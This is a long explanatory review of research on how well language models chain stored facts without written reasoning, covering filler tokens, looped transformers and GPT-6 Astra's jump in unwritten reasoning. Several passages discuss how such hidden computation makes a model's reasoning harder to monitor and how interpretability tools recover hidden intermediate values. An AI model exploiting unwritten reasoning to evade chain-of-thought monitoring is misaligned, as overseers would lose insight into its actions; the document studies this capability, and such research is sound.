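Their score, latent composability, is the share of combined questions a model answers correctly among those where it can state both facts, so it is roughly one minus the compositionality gap. When they ran similar questions without the filters and checks, the models scored about three times as high on average, which would have considerably overstated the models' reasoning.

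### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The scores of the best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, depended almost entirely on the type of bridge entity.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly, and the kind of bridge made much less difference. Its low totals without a chain of thought mostly reflect questions with a year as the bridge, which make up about 96% of the surviving questions. Evans's question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature the year Taylor Swift was born is of this type, and GPT-4o would probably have missed most questions like it without a chain of thought.

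Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining text presents facts about countries together, or already combined, much more often than facts about years. An article on a university may well mention the national language, but few texts refer to 1984 as the year of an actress's birth and then name that year's Nobel laureate. Their explanation would fit the experiments on small networks, which learned to use a fact as a second step only if they had practiced using it that way.

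The difference also shows up inside the network. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes, the same method as Biran and colleagues, to look for the bridge entity in Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. They found it more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Some of the failures with years may therefore begin at the first lookup, before the network needs the second fact.

The success with countries is based on few questions, however. Only 166 of the 7,232 have a country as an intermediate step, and 101 of those ask for the national anthem of the country where some university is located. Doing well on these shows that a model can combine facts without writing, but not that it can do so for countries in general.

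OLMo 7B, one of the smaller models, gave a cleaner demonstration. Its developers publish its training text in order, along with snapshots of the model from during training, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that a question's starting name and answer had never appeared together in that text. They found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It combined the facts correctly at some point in only 13 cases. In 12 of those, it learned to state the single facts before it could answer the combined question, as expected if it was combining them.

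Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family, and Yang and colleagues doubted that adding weights alone would much improve reasoning without writing. Within about a year, newer models were answering a large share of the harder questions.

### Chains of numbers

On 1 January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published the test that showed this. Greenblatt made up combinations that nobody would have a reason to write down, instead of searching training text for combinations to remove.

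Every chain starts from a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which someone died, or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element by its atomic number, a state by the order in which it joined the Union, or the person who won a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus the number. From a state, the chain can go on to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from most of the award winners, to the year or the day of the month when they were born. Some of these answers are also numbers, so the chain can continue.

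In a two-hop question from the test, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. In a three-hop question, the model might have to name the flower of the Nth state to join the Union, where N is Mozart's age at death. It has to get from Mozart to 35, then to West Virginia, then to the rhododendron, and answer with only the flower.

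Greenblatt chose templates that each have many possible answers, so that a model that always gave the most likely one would score below 5%. The intermediate results also had to be hard to guess, because a model that could guess the number would need only the later steps. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "17th US president", which appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model hardly has to look anything up. Older models' scores suggest that these precautions worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which should be able to guess reasonably well, got very few of the two-hop questions right.

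The facts themselves were not the obstacle. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, the scores were much lower, and they varied widely between models. This table shows the two leading results, with and without filler tokens, which in this test meant counting from 1 to 300 after the question:

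| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. The three-hop score is no better than guessing. Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, but the best models were now answering questions with a number as an intermediate step, which GPT-4o had failed at in 2024. A score of 60% can't be explained by guessing, which gives less than 5%.

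Every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. A rough calculation suggests that a constant failure rate at each step doesn't fully explain this. A two-hop question has one unwritten result to pass on, and a three-hop question has two. If Gemini 3 Pro passed on each result successfully 60% of the time, it would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the measured 34%. It would then get about 22% of four-hop questions right, far more than any model did.

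The questions may partly explain this. All the four-hop examples that Greenblatt lists require an obscure fact as an intermediate step, either the day of the month an award winner was born or the number of counties in a state. A model can know such a fact when asked directly and still be slow to recall it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since answered questions with longer chains, so four hops was a limit of those models, not of language models in general.

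Greenblatt also tried the same chains with the facts in the context. The prompt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each step, such as the physics laureate for each year. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling a fact, so this isn't quite a fair comparison with recall from the weights. It does show that the model can do four steps in a row in an immediate answer, and that most of the difficulty is in retrieving the facts along the way.

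How easily a model can recall a fact seems to matter, as well as whether it knows the fact. On a narrower set of questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes Gemini's drop to its unusually good recall of award winners, which the narrower set left out.

### How far to trust the 60%

Greenblatt describes the questions as not very diverse. They come from a small number of templates, nearly all depend on a whole number, and many involve US states or a handful of prizes. A model that had learned those few lists very thoroughly would score higher on this test than its general ability to chain facts would justify. The drop in Gemini's score on the narrower set hints that something like this happened.

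The other doubt concerns only Gemini 3 Pro, because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the model's reply, so that it had to continue with an answer, and by counting every reply that came with reasoning as wrong. But the test ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and the model might sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

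Most of the evidence suggests that Gemini's scores did not depend on hidden reasoning. It scored at chance on four-hop questions, which it could surely have answered with hidden reasoning. Greenblatt also capped its replies at 20 tokens, too few for much reasoning, and the scores hardly changed when he lifted the cap. The workaround could also have lowered the scores, since it put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training. Neither problem affects the Claude models, because users can turn off their reasoning, and Opus 4's 31% is still about three times GPT-4's score.

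### Adding facts and chaining them

Some questions require several facts that don't depend on one another. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. To test this, Gao set up a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, Gao asked whether, by 2026, any model could immediately give the sum of the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The rules barred written steps, special training on such questions, and worked examples in the prompt.

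Greenblatt found that by the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 could do this in all 128 attempts with no worked examples. Gemini 3 Pro could too, though Greenblatt had to give it 20 worked examples to keep it from reasoning. Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong.

The question's wording supports that conclusion, but Gao set a higher standard in the comments. A model that knew 99% of such facts and did 99% of such sums correctly should, in Gao's view, get nearly 98% of the combinations right, and a much lower score would mean something was missing. Gao had faulted an earlier Gemini model because it got the original question right but badly missed another that was no harder. On a larger set of similar sums, with no worked examples but with the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 got 84.7% right, which is good but falls short of Gao's standard.

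Gao's second, harder question adds one step. It asks for the name of the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

The same thing happened on the larger sets. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of the sums right, but only 36.0% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Opus 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. Both models can easily name an element from its atomic number. The two sets don't draw on exactly the same facts, but a difference this large must come mainly from the extra step.

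The order of the lookups explains it. When a network has to add two numbers, it can look up both at the same time, as Wang and colleagues' small transformer did with two people's ages. To name the element, it must finish the sum before it can start the last lookup, and few layers may be left by then.

Models still make mistakes when the lookups run side by side. Greenblatt also asked for the sum of three or more facts, and the models did better than on chains with the same number of facts, but by less than he had expected. With six facts to add and 300 numbers of filler, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total about 75% of the time, when a typical total was 288. Its answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left out a fact.

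### Counting to 300

Filler tokens can improve a model's score even though they add no facts to the context, since the tester writes them and they are the same for every question. They add computation, because the network can process the question further at each token that comes after it. A row of 300 numbers gives the network several hundred more positions to do this before it answers.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered directly, and left open whether larger models would. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt found that newer models do benefit, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not. Counting to 300 before answering raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics, without written reasoning, from 45.2% to 51.0%. Rows of dots and Latin dummy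 text worked about as well.

A model might do better because the prompt leads it to expect extra room to think. Greenblatt tested this by announcing filler tokens and then leaving them out. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, about the same as without the announcement. It scored 50.4% when the filler was included without explanation, so the improvement came from the tokens themselves.

Repeating the question helps about as much as counting, and weaker models gain more from it. Repetition helps most when the prompt offers little other help. With no worked examples in the prompt, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%. Repetition may help because every word in a second copy can draw on the whole question, while the early words in the first copy can't draw on the later ones, though Greenblatt didn't test this.

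Filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions. This is surprising because filler gives a network more room for parallel computation, while chained facts would seem to need more layers. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula, extra text adds very little to the longest chain of steps a network can run. Perhaps, with hundreds of places to start a lookup, one lookup finishes early enough for the next step to use its result.

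### What the filler tokens hold

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used simpler questions than Greenblatt's to study what happens inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler. On questions that add a given number to a single fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 54% to about 72%. On two-hop questions, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, it raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the models use it to work on the question.

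Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to show that, over a row of filler dots, DeepSeek retrieved facts it had not written out. When it had to add two atomic numbers, the first appeared early in the row and the second further along, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

A number that a researcher can read may still not affect the answer. To test that, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran one question, copied the stored internal results for its filler tokens, and put them into a run of the other. The answer to the copied question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. For sums of two facts, copying only the 12 filler tokens where one of the facts was readable had nearly the whole effect, while copying the other 41 did very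 little. The answer therefore depends in part on facts held at particular filler tokens.

Filler doesn't seem to work like a written chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues compared the two on systems of equations, where the model calculates from numbers in the prompt instead of recalling facts. In a written solution, each intermediate result appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. Over filler, the results appeared in the same order of layers as in an immediate answer, but spread over more tokens. If this also holds for chained facts, filler gives the ordinary computation more space without adding steps to it.

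There is also evidence that filler can help even when the model isn't using it to work on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them. Filler still helped on multiplication problems without worked examples. The model can't have used those tokens to solve the problem, and the researchers suggest that the extra text may change where the model directs its attention. This was one task in one model, which gained little or nothing from counting in Greenblatt's tests. The result doesn't undo the copying experiments, but it means that a gain from filler is not enough to show that a model was looking up facts.

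Wrong answers show most clearly where unwritten reasoning breaks down. When DeepSeek got a sum of two facts wrong despite the filler dots, both facts could still be read at the dots, but the sum could not. The model failed to add the facts even though it had found both and neither lookup depended on the other.

Brauer and colleagues also built a tool that recovers such hidden values without being told what to look for. It lists the words that stand out most at the filler tokens, and a second language model guesses from the list what the first model was working on. The guesses included the hidden value 82% to 94% of the time, partly because of context such as element names on the list. With only numbers left on the list, the rate for DeepSeek's two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%. The tool needs access to a model's internals, which Google doesn't release for Gemini 3 Pro, so outside researchers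 can't check whether its 300 numbers hold the missing steps of a three-hop chain.

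## GPT-6 Astra: longer unwritten chains

Until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, language models could chain about three facts without writing out the steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered roughly a third of Greenblatt's three-hop questions, and every model in that test scored at or near chance on four hops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models when written reasoning is blocked, including on tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room for intermediate steps in the answer.

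### From Einstein's birthplace to a chemical element

Rohan Subramani tested how far this extends to chains of stored facts. Subramani suspected that Astra's high scores on existing tests came from problems in its training data, and so wrote 24 new questions. Subramani asked Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 of the questions 20 times each and the other two 50 times each, for a total of 540 answers per model.

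OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, so Subramani instructed the models not to reason and to give the final answer as their first token. OpenAI's API counts reasoning tokens, and the count was zero for every answer. Astra also got some of the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it had been doing hidden reasoning.

Four of the questions, each longer than the last, share the same final steps. The first asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after. The model has to recall the inventor, count the letters and find the element. The second describes Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it. The third also replaces the Danube with the longest river that flows through the German city of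 Ulm, and the fourth replaces Ulm with Albert Einstein's birth city. Subramani left the answers out of the version posted on a public forum to keep them out of later models' training data.

| Question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

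The step totals in the second column include counting the letters. Sol almost always fails once it has to find Belgrade itself. Astra loses 30 points there and 42 more when it has to recall where Einstein was born, even though his birthplace is well known. The difference between the Danube and Ulm results is small enough to be chance. A model with a fixed chance of error at each step would decline more evenly, so the last drop looks more like a limit on the length of the chain.

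Astra answered some questions correctly every time. One was to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake, which Sol never got right. When Subramani replaced "sake" with a description of Japan's flag and its national drink, Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once in 20 attempts. Both models failed every time to decode a short coded message, even though the prompt included a worked example.

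Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one needs a somewhat rare fact, and Sol's at two to three. Subramani suspects that the hop counts on the published charts are one too low, describes the study as less systematic than the existing measurements, and suggests that others add error bars and try more models.

The 540 answers also come from only 24 questions, and several of those are versions of one another. Asking a question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but is weak evidence of how it would do on others of the same length. The questions in the table above are among seven that Subramani chose as instructive, and Sol does badly on all seven. Over the full set, Astra was never worse than Sol.

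A model might also skip some of the steps, as Subramani acknowledges. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model could guess the inventor without working out which river flows through Ulm. Astra can't always have done this, because the extra steps at the start lowered its accuracy. A model could also guess the element, since most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements. Astra's 20% on the longest question may therefore be little better than guessing, but its 62% and 70% are much harder to explain that way.

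### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Other researchers measure a model's no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without written reasoning. They fit a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and find where it crosses 50%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which had too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the short-answer benchmarks alone gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got about 19 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI's system card cites, measured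 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The time horizon is a poor guide to chains of facts, because Astra often misses questions that Subramani estimates a person who knew all the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes.

### Why a loop could help with stored facts

If a looped transformer has L layers and runs them R times, each round computes

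h(r+1) = f(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1,

where h(0) stands for the numbers that represent the question, and f for the whole stack of layers.

Looping could matter more for stored facts than for other kinds of computation, because each round starts again at the first layer and can use a fact stored in any layer. The network then needs only one copy of each fact.

Writing a fact out has the same advantage but passes on only one token at a time, while a loop passes on all the numbers the network has computed at every position in the text. Subramani suggests this is why looping may favor unwritten chains of facts even in a network that is not much deeper overall.

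### Experiments with looped networks

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on small networks trained from scratch. The researchers taught the networks 40,000 invented facts connecting 2,000 items, along with 273,600 two-hop questions and answers. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-hop training questions, then asked the networks to combine those facts with one another. Balesni and colleagues' models had failed at a similar task, which used the facts about Russ and Hay.

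An ordinary four-layer network never learned the task. A network that ran the same four layers twice did learn it, after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and running them four times cut that to about 2,000. Kohli and colleagues also trained an ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice and has twice the weights. It found the bridge entity but could not take the second step, and it failed completely however long they trained it. The eight-layer network was as deep as the four layers run twice, so reusing the layers made the difference.

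The network with four rounds first memorized its training data, then learned to answer new questions about practiced facts, and finally learned to combine unpracticed facts. Reaching the last stage took on the order of a hundred times as long as fitting the training data, and developers of large models don't normally repeat their training text thousands of times.

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker result. Its invented world was split into two separate groups of 500 items. The networks learned all the facts about both groups but practiced two-hop questions only on the first. An ordinary network scored close to 0% on two-hop questions about the second group. A looped network with half the weights scored 8.3%, although it got 71.1% of new questions about the first group right. Items in the second group never appeared in the practice two-hop questions, whereas in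 Kohli and colleagues' data an item from an unpracticed fact could still appear in other two-hop questions. This probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

To find the cause, Fu and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the network's internal numbers after the first round. The right name had a probability of essentially 100% in both groups, so the network had already found the bridge entity. But those numbers only weakly resembled the list that represents the same name when the network reads it as a word. The first round had produced the name in a form that the second round had hardly learned to use.

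To test this, they changed the internal numbers between the two rounds, without any further training:

h ← (1 − α) × h + α × e(b),

where h is the set of internal numbers at the point where the bridge entity appears, b is the name the network itself rates as most likely there, e(b) is the list for that name as an input word, and α sets the strength of the change. With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, it approached 100%.

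This is close to what happens when a model writes the name down, since the second round receives a clean copy of the word, except that no word appears in the context. The network had the facts in its weights and could retrieve them, but it could use the first fact in the next step only after converting it back into something like a word. Fu and colleagues built this conversion into a new design, DiscoLoop, which adds a blend of likely words to the internal numbers after each round. DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups, and about 95% on the second group when the facts were in English sentences. In a general language model with 440 million weights, it raised the average score on seven standard benchmarks only from 49.3 to 50.5.

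Looped models also take time just to retrieve a fact. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, used Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies to train networks based on ByteDance's Ouro models. After each round of the loop, they measured how much of each fact a small trained decoder could read from the network's internal numbers. For a birth city drawn from 200 possibilities, that amount is log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, minus the decoder's remaining uncertainty about the city.

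The more people a network had learned about, the later its facts became readable. A network with four rounds reached 95% of its final score halfway through when it had learned about 20,000 people, but only near the end of the last round when it had learned about 100,000, which would leave almost no room for a second lookup. Looped networks were still faster than ordinary networks that were just as wide and ran the same total number of layers. At the heaviest load, the looped network had half of its final information after 65% of its computation, while the ordinary networks needed 81% to 88%.

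The delay depends on how the network is trained. Massoli and colleagues trained networks to give the answer after every round instead of only at the end, and fitted a separate decoder to each round. In all eight setups, nearly all the information was readable after the first round. How quickly a looped model retrieves facts may therefore depend on choices that its developers don't usually publish.

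Massoli and colleagues also checked whether looped networks go through the intermediate steps, using a six-round model that Kohli and colleagues had released. The model answered ten-hop questions, and the bridge entities appeared inside it in the order of the chain. Massoli and colleagues then replaced the part of its internal numbers that represented the entity reached so far with the part for a different entity. Within one more round, the later entities changed to match, and so did the final answer. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. This model clearly passes through the bridge entities, which is in doubt for ordinary networks. However, it has a vocabulary of only 217 symbols and learned its facts from training designed for the purpose.

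### What OpenAI has said about the architecture

The Information reported shortly before the release that Astra uses looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), the news site compared the design to a research model from Jonas Geiping and colleagues that can run up to 64 rounds, and said OpenAI was limiting its use of looping to keep the chain of thought readable.

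OpenAI's public statements are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the launch announcement, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in response to the report that the depth of the computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This neither confirms nor rules out looping. Raschka points out that a network with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement, but thinks it highly likely that Astra does loop.

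*How concerned should we be* guesses three to four rounds. It assumes that one pass through Astra is somewhat shallower than GPT-4, but at least half as deep. Pachocki's statement allows a total depth of at most twice GPT-4's. Four rounds would reach that limit if each pass were half as deep as GPT-4, and three rounds would reach it if each were two thirds as deep. The guess depends on the assumed depth of a single pass, which OpenAI hasn't published.

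### Why Astra improved

Subramani's first suspicion was that Astra had seen the test questions in training. That could explain part of the mathematics result, but not Astra's answers to questions written after it was trained. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on many other questions of the same type. Karmim and colleagues found that practice taught small models to combine facts only about the people it covered, so Astra's training would have to be very broad to help with a new question about airports and rivers.

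OpenAI says that a more capable model needs fewer written steps. The launch announcement gives this as one reason why Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the Russ and Hay experiments, attributed the change to more intelligent models and not to "architecture changes". Raschka also thinks that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's success and that looping may help a bit. As evidence, Raschka cites GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, which uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance.

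General progress had also been making unwritten chains longer for years, as Greenblatt's scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro show, but the no-CoT time horizon had been doubling only about once a year. The UK institute's mathematics figures for Sol and Astra differ by a factor of 8.6, or about three doublings, which would have taken roughly three years at that pace. Subramani argues that calling Astra more intelligent doesn't explain the difference, because some specific mechanism must let the model do more steps in a row, such as retrieving more facts and working on them.

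Looping is an obvious candidate, and the small depth increase that Pachocki described doesn't rule it out. According to *How concerned should we be*, earlier research on time horizons suggested that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. By that rule, doubling the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, which is most of the measured jump. The calculation is fragile because the rule comes from experiments on open models with several confounding factors, loops may add less than new layers do, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is.

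According to the same post, total depth matters much more than how a network reaches it, so 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. Kohli and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise for stored facts. Their looped and ordinary networks were equally deep, but only the looped one could combine facts it had never practiced combining. Comparing depth alone could therefore understate what a looped model can do with its stored facts.

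Without written reasoning, Astra scored 100% on a test of causal reasoning, up from 44% for GPT-5.5, and 100% on chained lookups, up from 63%. On school-leaving exam questions, which depend more on knowledge, its score without written reasoning rose by only 8 or 9 points. This pattern is what one would expect if Astra can do more steps in a row, but it doesn't show whether the cause is loops, more layers, or better use of the layers it has.

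Separating these explanations would require running the same model with different numbers of rounds, which only OpenAI can do with Astra. Greenblatt has asked the company whether it could easily increase the number. In Kohli and colleagues' small networks, adding rounds after training allowed longer chains than any in the training data, but too many rounds made the answers worse.

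## Single facts a model reaches only by thinking first

Most of the questions so far required a model to retrieve a fact and then use it, for example to find a second fact or compare two numbers. Others require only the fact itself, such as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Models have nothing to work out for these questions, but they still answer more of them correctly when they write a chain of thought first.

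*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why a model can reach some single facts only by thinking first. In the earlier experiments, a model wrote out a fact it could already state and then used it. Here the fact is the answer, so if writing helps, it must help the model find the fact.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The models write a chain of thought before answering when reasoning is on and answer immediately when it is off. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference between them can't come from a difference in what the model has stored.

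They tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions, without a search tool. SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection of hard factual questions on many subjects. The questions in EntityQuestions are built from templates, and the researchers used 250 from each of four templates: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book, and who someone married. These four kinds of question have many possible answers, so a model can't do well by guessing.

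A single attempt shows only whether the right answer is the one the model tends to give. To find out whether the model can produce it at all, Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 answers per question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n answers are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose 2 of the 100 answers to a question are right. Then pass@1 is 2%. Ten answers drawn at random miss both right ones with a probability of 90/100 × 89/99, or about 81%, so pass@10 is about 19%. By the same calculation, pass@50 is about 75%. If none of the 100 answers is right, pass@k is zero for every k. The score for a whole set is the average over its questions.

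If scores with reasoning stay higher than scores without it as the number of attempts, k, grows, that suggests reasoning brings out answers the model would otherwise almost never give. If reasoning only made the model more likely to give answers it already gave occasionally, the gap would close, because enough attempts without reasoning would turn up the same answers.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. On SimpleQA Verified, Qwen3-32B's score nearly doubled. To compare models, the researchers averaged the relative gain over all values of k from 1 to 100, giving more weight to larger ones:

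Ω = Σ k × (on − off) / off, divided by Σ k,

where "on" and "off" are the pass@k scores in the two modes. Values of k above 50 carry about three quarters of the weight. By this measure, the weaker a model was, the more it gained. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that stronger models are already better at recalling facts without reasoning.

### Stored facts that direct answers miss

The gap suggests that the models store facts they fail to give when they answer at once, but pass@k doesn't test storage separately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests it in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers gave each model the part of a passage that comes just before a fact and had the model either continue the passage or answer a question about the fact, without reasoning. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time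 on either task, and as known only if the model also passed four questions without the passage, two of which ask for the fact in reverse.

The leading models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, they failed on only 11% to 12%. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not otherwise know, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference should be smaller if reasoning mainly helped models guess or work out an answer. However, the passage may help a model guess, so some of the "stored" facts may not have been in the weights.

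Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages by 20.1 points, and of facts from popular pages by 11.3. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between ordinary and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Writing before answering had not helped the biography models with reversed questions, but large models may have read many Wikipedia facts in both directions. They may also be able to write down a candidate name and check it in the direction they know. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones for almost all the models.

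Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the gains on SimpleQA Verified come from questions that require several steps. The set's labels mark 903 of the 1,000 questions as single-step. The study compared the gain on questions labeled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning with the gain on the rest. It found no sign that the gain was larger on the complex questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have gained on them at all.

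That comparison involves few complex questions and wide margins of error, and a set built for multi-step questions gives a different result. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested six models with reasoning on and off. One of its sets, FRAMES, has questions like which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Five of the six models gained more points from reasoning on FRAMES than on the original SimpleQA, and GPT-5 gained 50 points on FRAMES compared with 21 on SimpleQA. So breaking a question into steps does matter for multi-step questions. Gekhman and colleagues' result is better evidence that reasoning also helps on single-step questions.

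### "Let me think."

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that part of the gain comes from the computation that extra tokens allow, regardless of their content. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

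The model might also answer better because its reasoning mode is on, for instance if it had seen more training examples in that mode. The researchers therefore ran a version with "Let me think." written only once. It did consistently worse than the long version, so the length of the text mattered. The effect resembles the gain from filler tokens on multi-hop questions. Brauer and colleagues could read retrieved facts at those tokens inside open models.

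The Pennington question is one of the cases that the model answered correctly with the repeated sentence. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 2019 as the year of her induction. With reasoning, it correctly gave 2018, although its chain of thought only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. It also gave 2018 with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, but it was wrong again with the sentence written once.

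On SimpleQA Verified, the gain from meaningless text grew up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank steadily at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. No length matched real reasoning on the Ω measure, which mostly reflects large values of k.

On a single attempt, meaningless text came much closer to matching the model's ordinary reasoning. With that reasoning, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, so the repeated sentence provided roughly three quarters or more of the gain. The comparison is approximate, because the two higher scores leave out a few dozen questions from each set, but it suggests that the content of the reasoning matters most for answers the model rarely gives. Gekhman and colleagues ran these tests, and the ones below, only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may differ in other models.

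### Facts that lead to other facts

The chains of thought listed possible answers, described searches and recalled facts related to the question. They rarely contained a step-by-step argument. Gekhman and colleagues propose that the related facts make the right answer easier to retrieve, and call this factual priming. They compare it to a psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

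Before models learned to reason at length, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*. They prompted models to recite a relevant passage from memory and then answer from it. In their example, a student asked for the tenth decimal of pi has probably never read a sentence that states it, but can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the 5. With recitation, the accuracy of Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM model on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, rose from 25.8% to 28.7%. Sun and colleagues took a majority vote over 20 recitations but compared it with a single direct answer, so voting may account for some of the gain.

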